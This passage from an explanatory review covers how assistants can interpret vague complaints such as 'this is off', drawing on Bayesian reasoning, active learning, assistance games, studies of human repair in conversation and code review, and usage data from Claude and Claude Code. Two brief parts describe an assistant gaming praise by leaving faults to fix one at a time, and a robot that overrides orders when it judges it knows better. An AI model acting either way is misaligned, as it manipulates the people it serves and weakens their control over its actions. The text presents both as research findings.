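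However, the assistant needs to know how often each fault leads to this particular message, not how often it leads to any complaint. Someone who notices the wrong year will often just name it. Suppose complaints about tone and length are always as vague as "this is off", but only one in six complaints about facts is. The chance that a factual error produces such a vague complaint is then 0.9 ÷ 6 = 0.15. The ratio becomes 5:3:1, and the factual error is again the least likely fault. So the vagueness of a complaint can be a clue to the fault, if the assistant has a realistic idea of how people complain.

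The assistant can also learn by revising. With the original complaint rates, suppose it makes the speech less formal and the user replies, "still off". If formality had been the only problem, there would have been only a 5% chance of a second complaint. The probability that formality was the problem therefore falls from 46% to 6%, while the probability that it was length rises to 56% and that it was a factual error to 37%. The second complaint is as vague as the first but more informative, because the revision would have satisfied some users and not others.

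### Choosing questions that people can answer

The assistant can also ask for evidence. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) uses the term active learning for any situation in which a learner looks for data instead of waiting to receive it. The main advantage is that the learner needs less data, because it requests only data that might change its current hypothesis. In uncertainty sampling, a simple form of active learning, the learner asks the question whose answer it is least able to predict.

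This can work badly when a person has to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast a user wants it to reach for a plate, and treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. It asks whether the user would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. The two options divide the range in half, so the robot can't predict the answer, but the user can't tell the two speeds apart.

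Bıyık and colleagues mainly criticised volume removal, a popular method that picks the question expected to eliminate the most hypotheses about what the person wants. They proved that asking the user to choose between two identical options gets the best possible score by this measure. The user can only pick at random, so the calculation halves the weight of every hypothesis and counts half the total as eliminated. But the robot has learned nothing, because the hypotheses are still as likely relative to one another as they were before, like the three faults in the speech after the bare complaint.

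Their remedy is to choose questions by information gain, but to allow for users who are unsure of their answer:

information gain = H(answer) − average over θ of H(answer given θ).

H is entropy, which measures in bits how hard the answer is to predict. The first term is the assistant's uncertainty about what the user will say. The second is the user's own uncertainty about their answer, given what they want. The formula in the previous section had only the first term because it assumed an accurate answer. Suppose the assistant can't predict whether the user will choose a speech of 290 words or one of 310, and the user would have to choose at random. Asking gains 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the choice is between 150 and 500 words, and the assistant still can't predict the answer but any user would be 95% sure of theirs, asking gains 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

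In a user study, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm reaching past obstacles. Each question showed two movements and asked which was better. In each experiment, participants answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they were also less likely to find the two movements indistinguishable when answering these questions, and afterwards they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from them.

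The questions were therefore easier and more useful, though none followed a complaint. The researchers had also asked participants to rank the relevant features beforehand, to help them answer consistently. A user who has just written "this is off" has had no such preparation. Still, the result suggests that an assistant could help people who can't diagnose a fault by showing them two openings for the speech that differ clearly, preferably in only one respect. In part of their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues favored questions whose options differed mainly in one feature, because people may find these easier to interpret.

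They also worked out when the robot should stop asking questions. Each question has a penalty for things such as the time it takes to answer, and the robot should stop as soon as no question has an information gain above its penalty. They proved that looking one question ahead is enough, since earlier answers can only reduce what a later question adds. The proof doesn't apply to the value of information, because some facts are useful only in combination, like the 25-minute limit in the shared-ride task. Information gain is measured in bits, so the penalty has to be in bits as well, and it isn't obvious how many bits should represent a minute of someone's time. To test the stopping rule, the researchers set the penalty using trial runs with simulated users.

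Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, instead used the value of information to decide when to ask. Their assistant asks which of two actions the person prefers only when it expects the answer to improve its next decisions by more than a set amount. In a driving simulation with hidden preferences about lanes, speed and following distance, it asked fewer questions than assistants that asked at random or when they were most uncertain, and scored higher than both. A simulated expert answered the questions, which again weren't about criticism.

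### When the assistant's model of the person is wrong

All these methods rely on a model of how people's wishes lead to what they say. In the speech example, the model consists of the complaint rates and the list of possible faults, either of which can be wrong.

#### Praise and blame as messages

One possible mistake is to treat feedback as a score. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked people to train virtual dogs to follow a path into a house without entering the garden. In the first experiment, each of 24 dogs took one step, and participants responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Of the 39 participants in the analysis, 36 gave rewards that would have misled a dog that only wanted as much reward as possible. For example, many gave a treat for every step towards the house and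 didn't punish steps back enough to cancel out the reward, so such a dog would have walked back and forth for ever without going in.

The feedback makes sense as a message, since a treat for a step along the path means "yes, that way". But the participants weren't all sending the same message. One group of 15 used rewards and punishments to show whether a step was correct. Another group of 16 mostly rewarded dogs for being on the path and punished them for being in the garden, whichever way they were going. A dog that interpreted the second group's rewards the way the first group meant theirs would conclude that walking along the path away from the house was correct.

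People also seem to treat feedback as a message when they receive it. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021) that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates just as much.

The equivalent in a chat would be a user who says "better" after each improvement to a speech, meaning that the assistant is on the right track. An assistant trying to collect praise would get more of it by leaving some faults in the first draft and fixing them one at a time. These experiments covered criticism as well as praise, but the criticism was a shock or a scolding for a dog, and it was always clear which step it was for.

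#### Complaints that fit none of the hypotheses

The assistant's list of possible faults may also be incomplete. The speech might contain a joke that the colleague would find hurtful, a fault that isn't on the list. Bayes' rule can't reveal the missing fault because it only divides probability among the options it starts with, so the assistant would suspect the tone, the length and the facts as strongly as before.

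*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem with a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. In one example, the robot's model of human preferences includes the robot's distance from the table but not whether the mug is upright. When someone turns the mug upright, a robot using a standard learning method treats the push as evidence about the table, learns a false preference and starts to oscillate.

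Their method first estimates how well any of the robot's hypotheses can explain the push. The robot learns from the push as usual if one of them explains it well, and learns little or nothing if none does. To test the estimate, they asked 12 people to correct the robot once each, by changing its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. They then varied which of these features the robot's model included. The estimate was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was trying to correct (p = 0.0017).

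This doesn't tell the robot what the person wants, and it doesn't always expose the gap. When the researchers had people demonstrate how to keep the cup away from their body, some of the movements also happened to avoid a laptop. The robot's hypotheses covered avoiding the laptop but not the body, so it confidently drew the wrong conclusion. Bobu and colleagues expect more cases like this as a robot's range of hypotheses grows, because one of them is more likely to fit by chance. Language models may be especially prone to this because they can come up with a plausible reason for almost any complaint.

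A bare complaint makes the problem worse because any fault could explain it. One remedy is to add "something else" to the list. Suppose the assistant gives it a starting probability of 4%, taken from "fine", and the usual 80% chance of leading to a complaint. After "this is off", the probability of something else is only 8%. If the assistant then makes the speech less formal, shortens it, corrects the facts and still gets a complaint, it rises to 60%. The user can't bring up the joke by answering a closed question about tone or length, but might in answer to an open one. If three rewrites would annoy the user, the assistant has good reason to ask the open question earlier.

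#### When to do as the person says

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that uses orders as evidence of what the person wants and then does what seems best. An obedient robot is best if the person never makes mistakes, but if they sometimes do and the robot's model of them is accurate, inferring what they want gives better results on average. As the second robot learns more, it eventually follows only the orders that are right.

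That conclusion depends on the accuracy of the robot's model. In simulations where the model left out features that the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm, making the robot more obedient than it needed to be but still better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. This is in some tension with Bobu and colleagues' warning, because a model with more features is less likely to lack the right explanation, but it is harder to detect when that explanation is missing.

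Milli and colleagues also devised a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, checks whether it would have obeyed if it had inferred the person's wishes from that order alone. If its model includes everything that matters, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is often no, that is a sign that something is missing, and the robot keeps following orders. In the simulations, this avoided much of the loss from missing features and did no harm when nothing was missing.

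A correction such as "make it less formal" is much like an order. An assistant that doesn't understand why the user wants the change should probably make it anyway, at least on matters of taste such as tone. But a comment such as "this is off" contains no instruction to follow. The closest the assistant can come to obeying is to ask what the user would like changed, so the case for asking is stronger when it has reason to doubt its understanding of the user.

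### Learning a reward first or learning while helping

Developers usually finish a chat assistant's reward model before they use it to train the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a similar arrangement as a special case of the assistance game, in which the robot first learns and then works alone. Once it is working alone, it receives no more evidence about θ, so the best it can do is act on its average estimate.

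Without that division, the assistant can postpone its questions. It can draft the anecdotes for the speech without knowing how formal the ending should be, ask about the ending when it gets there, and skip questions that turn out not to matter. It can also treat each complaint as evidence of what this particular user wants, whereas a finished reward model reflects what other people preferred in the past. The disadvantage is that the assistant has to plan under uncertainty, and its developers need a realistic model of how people behave.

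*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) showed how to simplify the planning by assuming that the person responds to each situation according to a fixed pattern. Finding the assistant's best strategy then becomes a planning problem for a single agent that can't observe θ, as *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) explains. The assumption leaves out people who adjust how they teach as the assistant improves.

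Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, showed that assistants can learn on their own that seeking information is useful. They trained an assistant together with a second program that stood in for the person. The pair had to collect one of two kinds of object, such as lemons or plums, and only the second program was told which. The two could communicate only by moving, and in some tasks the assistant learned movements that served as questions. When the researchers penalized the second program for moving, the assistant earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points, compared with 1.3 of 4.6 without the penalty. People who later took the second program's place scored significantly higher with the assistant than alone.

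#### AssistanceZero

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400. In their game, an assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft. The person can see a plan of the house, but the assistant has to infer it from what the person does. They both gain a point for each block placed or removed correctly and lose a point for each one placed or removed incorrectly.

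PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible actions. With a simulated person, the resulting assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained to imitate a human helper built about 3% and saved the person only a few actions.

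The assistant's quality depended heavily on the simulated person it trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight versions, partly based on 18 recorded sessions in which five people built houses. The versions that played as well as they could predicted real people's actions poorly and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from training with versions that combined imitation of people with some planning.

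Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each person built the same house alone, with two different AI assistants in turn, and with an experienced human player. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 5, participants gave AssistanceZero's assistant an average of 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero's assistant than alone.

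Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The person had pointed out only one misplaced block, and the assistant inferred from what it had learned about houses that the others were also wrong. This is evidence that an assistant can generalise from criticism, though the criticism was more precise than "this is off".

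The assistant couldn't ask questions because neither player could send messages. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models by treating each message as an action. One model would play a person with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it by the end of the conversation. They expect this to encourage clarifying questions, especially if the task is too complicated to describe in one or two messages. For the assistant to learn when to question a complaint, the simulated person would also have to complain as vaguely as real users do.

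## How people deal with unclear criticism from each other

People also get vague criticism from managers, friends and colleagues. Organizational psychologists have studied how employees find out what others think of their work. Sociologists and linguists have studied how people ask what someone just said or meant, and software researchers have studied how programmers handle confusion when they review each other's code. None of the studies below involved an AI assistant, and only those on code review concern comments on a particular piece of work, so their findings apply to assistants only by analogy.

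### Asking or watching at work

In *Feedback as an individual resource* (1983), the management researchers Ashford and Cummings distinguished between asking for feedback and inferring it from how others behave. An employee whose manager frowns at a report could ask what was wrong with it, or see whose reports the manager praises and copy their style. Ashford and Cummings argued that employees weigh the value of the information against the effort of getting it, the embarrassment of asking and the risk of misreading what they learn.

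*How are we doing after 30 years?* (Anseel, Beatty and colleagues, 2015) combined 69 studies of employees in real or closely simulated workplaces. Employees who saw more downsides to seeking feedback asked for it less (a correlation of −0.25, from eight studies with 1,366 people) but watched for it about as much (−0.01, from seven studies). Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.

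Employees who received more negative feedback also sought more feedback (a correlation of 0.26 across three studies). Only one study, of 387 people, separated asking for feedback from watching for it. In that study, negative feedback correlated much more strongly with asking (0.46) than with watching (0.11). Criticism may prompt people to ask, or people who ask a lot may hear more criticism.

Uncertainty doesn't seem to have the same effect. Employees who were unclear about what their job required sought feedback no more than others (0.00, from nine studies). This doesn't fit the decision theory well, since in that theory asking is worth more the less sure someone is of their best guess, other things being equal. One possible explanation is that people who ask don't stay uncertain for long.

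There is little evidence that asking improves performance. The correlation with performance was 0.13 for asking (four studies) and −0.03 for watching (two studies). The margins of error overlap slightly. The studies also measured how often people sought feedback on their work in general, not whether they asked what a particular criticism meant.

These drawbacks apply only partly to an assistant. It has no standing among colleagues to lose, so it has no reason to keep quiet out of embarrassment, although developers could recreate the problem by training it on the judgments of people who see questions as a sign of incompetence. When it asks a question, almost all the extra work falls on the user. An employee who asks too many questions feels some of that burden and learns to stop, but an assistant will hold back only if its developers have given it a reason to.

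An assistant is more likely than an employee to misread criticism, because it has less to observe. An employee who is too shy to ask what a manager meant can watch the manager for weeks. A chat assistant has the user's messages and perhaps a few other signs, such as which parts of the draft the user edited, so if it doesn't ask, it mostly has to guess.

People who ask for feedback seem to get more informative feedback. Fox School of Business' *Seek and Ye Shall Find* describes a study by Subodha Kumar and colleagues of about 11,000 feedback exchanges in four organizations. Employees who had asked for feedback tended to get lower scores but more detailed comments. For an assistant trying to improve a draft, the added detail would be worth the lower scores.

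### How people ask what someone meant

In conversation, people constantly have to fix remarks that someone has misheard or misunderstood, which researchers call repair. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) describes how English speakers do this, using a large collection of recorded conversations. It gives examples rather than counts.

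Questions about an unclear remark differ in how well they locate the problem. "Huh?" is the weakest, because it shows only that there is a problem. "Who?" is stronger, "All the what?" is stronger still because it repeats part of the remark, and "You mean...?" followed by a guess is the strongest. People prefer the stronger forms, and sometimes break off a weak question to ask a better one. If the first question doesn't work, the next is usually more specific. One listener, trying to find out where somebody's cousin taught, asked "Where?", then "Columbia?" and then "You mean Manhattan?"

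In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) tested whether this holds beyond English. They filmed families and friends talking in 12 languages from five continents, including Mandarin, Siwu and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation they found 2,053 requests for repair, about one every 1.4 minutes. Three types of question made up the vast majority of these requests in every language. The last column of the table below gives an equivalent of each type for the email about the late report.

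| Type of question | Example | Usual answer | After "this is off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "Huh?" | The speaker repeats the remark | "What do you mean?" |
| About one part | "Who?" | The speaker repeats or clarifies that part | "Which sentence is off?" |
| A guess to confirm | "She had a boy?" | The speaker says yes | "Do you mean the apology?" |

Open questions were common when people had trouble hearing or paying attention. Dingemanse and colleagues estimate that 78% of questions were open if there had been noise during the remark, and 76% if the listener had been busy with something else. Without either, the figure was 39%, and it fell to 17% if someone had already asked an open question and needed to ask again.

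Dingemanse and colleagues conclude that people ask the most specific question they can. This is considerate, since "Huh?" would be less work for the person asking but more for the other person. However, the conclusion rests on the overall pattern, because the recordings can't show how much each listener had understood. Of the questions from people who had apparently heard well enough, 39% were open ones like "Huh?", which is a lot if people are being as specific as they can.

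An assistant has less excuse than a person for asking an open question like "Huh?", because it receives every word of a typed complaint. People usually answer "Huh?" by repeating themselves, and a user who repeats "this is off" has added nothing. If an assistant has no idea what is wrong and must ask an open question, it should ask for something the user hasn't yet said.

A specific question also leaves the user less to write. The earlier calculation for the email assumed that every question takes the same effort to answer, and an open question was better than "Is it the greeting?" only if more than 60% of users could answer the open one. If a yes-or-no question takes half as much effort, that figure rises to 70%.

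A guess can steer the other person's answer, but recorded conversations suggest that people sometimes reject wrong guesses. Schegloff and colleagues observed that people seldom correct each other bluntly, but that when they do, it is often just after the other person has offered a guess. In one conversation, a speaker hinted at "a physical answer" to a friend's trouble in the bathroom. The friend guessed laxatives, and the speaker replied, "No, suppositories." That speaker knew exactly what he meant, though, whereas a user with only a vague feeling that an email is off has nothing definite to check a guess against.

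This difference also affects how much effort a clarifying question takes. Dingemanse and colleagues found that the question and its answer were together about as long as the original remark. Repair can be that quick because the speaker already has the missing information and has usually just said it. A user who has only said "this is off" may have to work out the answer for the first time, and it will probably be longer than the complaint.

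Schegloff and colleagues also observed that people often hear a request for repair as the start of a disagreement, which supports the earlier conjecture that "What do you mean?" can sound defensive after criticism. They observed too that people tend to wait a moment before asking, and that speakers often use the pause to clarify their own remark. A chat assistant replies as soon as the user sends the message, so a user who would have added "the tone, I mean" doesn't get the chance.

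### Confusion in code review

Code review is closer to an assistant's situation. A programmer submits a change to a shared program, colleagues comment on it, and the programmer revises it until they approve. The comments are written and often attached to a particular line, but *Understanding Practitioners' Expectations on Clear Code Review Comments* (2024) reports that 28.8% of comments in a sample of open-source projects were unclear in their relevance, the information they gave or their wording.

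In *Confusion in Code Reviews*, Ebert, Castor and colleagues studied what programmers do when they are confused. They first surveyed 4,645 people who had worked on the Android operating system, but received only 17 valid replies. Two more rounds on social media brought another 37. They also analysed 307 review comments that showed confusion.

Little of that confusion was about criticism. 41% of respondents felt confused at least half the time when reviewing code, but only 12% felt confused that often when others were reviewing theirs. Of the 507 reasons for confusion that Ebert and colleagues recorded, only nine concerned what somebody had meant by a message. The study is therefore better evidence of how professionals handle confusion in general than of how they respond to an unclear comment.

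The developers surveyed most often coped with unclear criticism by asking for information, which accounted for 36 of their 116 descriptions of coping. Another 28 involved studying the existing code, and 12 involved moving the discussion elsewhere, for instance to a meeting. These figures come from developers' own accounts, since the review comments contained no evidence of how they coped.

An assistant can copy the second strategy by rereading the conversation before it asks anything. If the user mentioned earlier that the client is already angry, the cheerful greeting is a likely problem. Asking "Is the greeting too cheerful, given how angry they are?" shows that the assistant was paying attention and saves the user from explaining the situation again, as "What feels off?" would require.

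Ebert and colleagues found that some reviewers approved changes they didn't understand instead of asking or investigating. One respondent called this the worst response because it is how serious bugs reach users. Someone receiving criticism does the equivalent when they change something and hope the reviewer is satisfied, as an assistant does when it silently guesses. Other developers abandoned their change instead of dealing with the comments.

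Questions in code review can also be objections. In earlier research that Ebert and colleagues cite, slightly under half of developers' questions in reviews were meant to get information. A programmer who reads "Why did you do it this way?" may reasonably suspect that the reviewer dislikes the approach.

### How far an assistant resembles a colleague

Colleagues usually know a lot about each other's work. A co-worker who is told that an email is off may have met the client and seen how they reacted to the last late report. A chatbot may know only what the user has typed, so its guesses will be worse and it gains more from asking what the user meant. Anseel and colleagues found that employees seek less feedback the longer they have been with an organization (a correlation of −0.19, from 11 studies), presumably because they already know more of the answers. An assistant with no memory of earlier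 conversations starts each one without that knowledge, as a new employee would.

A continuing relationship makes asking easier, too. Anseel and colleagues found that employees who got on well with their manager asked for more feedback (0.43, from three studies with 440 people). A manager who explains a complaint can also expect the explanation to help in later work. A user benefits in the same way only if the assistant remembers the explanation or the task is long, so an assistant with memory has a stronger case for asking about lasting preferences, such as how formal the user's emails should be.

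Colleagues are also less free than chatbot users to leave a conversation. In code review, a programmer who wants a change accepted has to settle the matter with the reviewer, even if that takes days, while a chatbot user can close the window. Kumar and colleagues found that people who gave feedback anonymously tended to write short comments or none at all, which suggests that people put less effort into feedback when nobody will know it came from them. A chatbot user isn't necessarily anonymous, but doesn't have to keep working with the assistant. So an assistant probably can't expect as full an answer as a colleague would get, and should ask for less.

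A reference librarian may be a better model than a colleague, since librarians routinely question people they have never met. Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, argues that what a visitor asks for is a compromise, several steps removed from what they originally wanted to know. Librarians therefore ask about the subject, why the person wants the information, and what kind of answer they expect. Taylor was writing about requests, not criticism, but the approach may suit users who can't diagnose a fault. Someone who can't say what is wrong with an email may still be able to say that the client should come away reassured, and that would be enough to make the apology or the greeting the more likely problem.

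## Criticism and clarifying questions in everyday use of AI

Saved conversations show how people criticise AI systems when no researcher has asked them to. Researchers have sorted a few hundred of these conversations by hand and used language models to sort far more. Anthropic has also published figures on how often its coding assistant stops to ask a question.

### Feedback in older chat logs

Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted the 13 bare complaints by hand in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the researchers went through the first 300 conversations in which the user had written more than once. Removing those that were offensive or not in English left 223, of which 77 contained feedback, 101 pieces in total.

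| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for something the answer should have made clear | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Makes a correction | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Makes a bare complaint | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Thanks or praises the model | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Bare complaints were therefore 13% of the feedback, though with so few cases the true share could be from about 8% to 21%. Of the 31 cases in which users told the model it was wrong, 13 (42%) were bare complaints, with nothing else added.

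A rephrased request can be nearly as uninformative about the fault as "that's incorrect". The user asks again without mentioning the answer, so the assistant has to compare the two requests to work out what was wrong. Counting rephrasings, the user left the fault unstated in 50 of the 92 negative cases. A rephrasing is still easier to act on, because the user has at least said what they want.

Many users don't reply to the assistant's answer. Only about a third of the million conversations had a second message from the user. For comparison, Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, in which other researchers had marked 48 errors but found only 11 pieces of feedback. The earlier argument for guessing assumed that users correct wrong guesses, but many of these users didn't. Someone who leaves after one answer may be satisfied or may have given up, and the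 assistant can't tell which.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users were mostly comparing models for a public ranking, and WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. The table shows how many of the labelled messages contained feedback.

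| User's message | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

These numbers don't quite add up to the totals that Liu and colleagues give, so they are approximate. The LMSYS column also overstates how common feedback is, because Liu and colleagues reused conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found to contain feedback. Liu's team chose the WildChat conversations at random, but there were only 34.

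Even so, once a conversation has gone on for a while, nearly every message seems to comment on the previous answer. This doesn't mean that the answers get worse, because satisfied users tend to leave, and the people still writing at the fifth message are mostly those who want something changed. The definition of feedback also covers requests that aren't complaints, such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?"

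Liu and colleagues looked for other reasons users might be unhappy. Refusals made up less than 3% of the models' responses, so they can't explain much of the criticism. Badly written requests explain some of it at most, since the requests that led to negative feedback were slightly worse than average in LMSYS-Chat-1M but not in WildChat.

Both collections contain conversations with older, much weaker systems, and people may criticise today's assistants differently. The language model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used to look for feedback also can't be relied on to count bare complaints in the full collections. In the conversations they had read themselves, it found 58 of the 101 cases of feedback and classified none of them as a bare complaint. Newer models are presumably better at this, but counts that rely entirely on a model could still miss bare complaints.

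### Friction in conversations with Claude

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, from between April 25 and May 9, 2026. The Stanford researchers wrote a list of questions about each conversation. Anthropic then used Clio, a tool in which a model reads the conversations, answers the questions and groups similar answers. To protect users' privacy, the researchers received only descriptions and totals for each group.

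The paper reports friction in 49.7% of the conversations and defines it as anything that slows a user's progress, including wrong answers, misunderstandings and "clarification loops". An assistant's questions can therefore count as friction, so an assistant that asked more wouldn't necessarily score better on this measure.

In 42.0% of the conversations with friction, both sides contributed, typically because the user left something out and Claude then misread the request. In another 18.8%, the only cause was that the user left something out. A clarifying question might have helped in these two groups, which together make up about 30% of all conversations. That figure is an upper limit, because Claude may have had no reason to suspect that it had misunderstood. The cause was a limit on what Claude could do in 28.5% of the conversations with friction and a made-up fact in 8.3%, and asking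 users what they meant would have done little about either problem.

#### What users did about it

Users tried to solve the problem themselves in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. Most often they corrected the misunderstanding or supplied what was missing (49.7%). Others restated their request (22.3%), and a few started again in the same chat (0.8%). In the older logs, rephrasings were twice as common as corrections, roughly the reverse of the ratio here. Perhaps people have learned that they can respond to a bad answer instead of starting again. But the categories differ. For example, Shao and colleagues' figure for corrections includes people who pasted in a document that Claude couldn't open.

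The researchers also had the model judge whether the friction was productive, meaning that it led to clarification, improvement or learning. The model judged it productive in 81.5% of conversations where users challenged Claude's reasoning, 80.3% where they asked for something simpler, and 76.8% where they corrected a factual error. Rewording the request worked less well. It was unproductive in 19.8% of cases, and in 40.4% when users reworded a request after removing an image.

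In all the successful strategies, users tell the assistant something specific about what is wrong or what they want instead. Specific criticism may work better than vague criticism, but this study can't show that because users chose their own strategies. A user who corrects a factual error already knows the answer, which makes the problem easy to fix, while a user who keeps rewording a request may be asking for something Claude can't do.

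Users' questions to Claude also had a high success rate, at 67.1%, but this figure doesn't cover Claude's questions to users. The definition of productive friction also favours questions, since it includes friction that leads to clarification.

The labels may be less accurate than the size of the study suggests. To test each one, the researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations themselves. The model's labels matched theirs 56% of the time at first, so they rewrote its instructions until all ten matched. They had no other hand-labelled conversations on which to test the final instructions, and they couldn't check the labels against the Claude conversations. They expect only a small number of mistakes, but ten conversations are too few to establish that, so a difference of a few percentage points between strategies means little.

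### Users who leave the repair to the assistant

One group of users in Shao and colleagues' study resembles the person who writes "this is off". When something went wrong, these users expected Claude to correct itself and gave it only a short command, a vague expression of dissatisfaction or a simpler version of the request. Some selected "no preference" when they had a choice.

Shao and colleagues don't report how large this group is or how its conversations turned out, but their other figures give an upper limit on its size. They classify the group as passive, and users were passive in at most 21.3% of the conversations with friction, or about 11% of all conversations. That share also includes people who changed the subject or gave up, so the group must be smaller. But some bare complaints were probably classified differently. A user who writes "this is off", gets another bad draft and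 then explains the problem might well count as having made a correction.

The best response isn't the same for everyone in the group. If a program crashes and the user writes "fix it", the goal is clear, and the assistant should look for the fault itself. If a user selects "no preference", asking again would probably get the same answer, so the assistant should pick an option and say which one.

Vague dissatisfaction is harder to handle. A user who calls the email about the late report "off" wants something in particular, or would at least recognise it, but has left the assistant to find it. As in the earlier calculations, the value of an open question depends on how many such users could answer it. Nobody has measured this, but these users seem less likely than most to give a detailed answer, so a specific question such as "Is it the greeting?" may be better.

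A short complaint is not good evidence that the user is angry or unwilling to answer a question. In 81.5% of all the conversations, the model described the user's manner as blunt, meaning terse requests without a "please" or any acknowledgement of Claude's work. It described the user's manner as rude in only 0.9%. Most people seem to write to Claude bluntly whether or not they are annoyed.

#### Who gives up

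Some users are more likely than others to leave when things go wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an assistant that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic used a model to rate each user's expertise in the task and judge whether the session succeeded. Anthropic then looked at sessions that had run into trouble, such as a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or an unhappy user.

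Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A session counted as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. About 60% of novices' troubled sessions ended in at least partial success, against roughly 80% for users of intermediate skill or above. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, on the same subject and of similar value, so the gap isn't simply due to novices choosing different tasks.

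The ratings of expertise depended partly on how precisely users gave directions and on whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so the study can't separate knowledge of a subject from skill at explaining what is wrong. This may not matter much for an assistant facing a vague complaint, because either way the users who give the least precise directions are the most likely to leave.

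In the email example, asking became better than guessing once about 6% of users left after a wrong guess. The 19% isn't directly comparable, because a troubled session may include many failures, some unrelated to misunderstanding, but it suggests that wrong guesses are riskier with novices than with experts. Novices are probably also the least able to answer "What feels off about it?", so an assistant should ask them something easier to keep them from leaving.

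### When Claude Code asks and when users interrupt

An assistant that works alone for minutes at a time can stop to ask a question, and its user can interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how often each happened in 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. User interruptions also became more frequent with complexity, but the increase was smaller. Overall, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

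People who had used Claude Code about ten times interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn is the work Claude Code does between one user message and the next. The more experienced users were also more likely to let it act without approving each step, so they seem to have moved from checking everything in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong.

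Anthropic then had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for Claude Code stopping in 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
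| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly about an unclear request. Offering a choice between approaches is also a closed question about what the user wants, so perhaps half the stops involved clarifying questions in the sense used here. Most of the others were requests for facts, access or permission.

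The choices Claude Code offered were at least the kind people like to make themselves. In Anthropic's later study of expertise, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and which approach to take, but only 20% of those about how to carry it out. This suggests that after a vague complaint, an assistant should ask what result the user wants and work out the details itself. For the email, it might ask whether to reassure the client or just inform them, and then choose the wording of the apology.

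In nearly a third of the interruptions, users supplied context or corrections. Claude Code could presumably have avoided some of these interruptions by asking first. In other cases, the user may not have known that a fact mattered until they saw Claude Code going wrong, and correcting it then took the least effort. Anthropic's figures don't show how many interruptions were of each kind.

#### Whether the questions were worth asking

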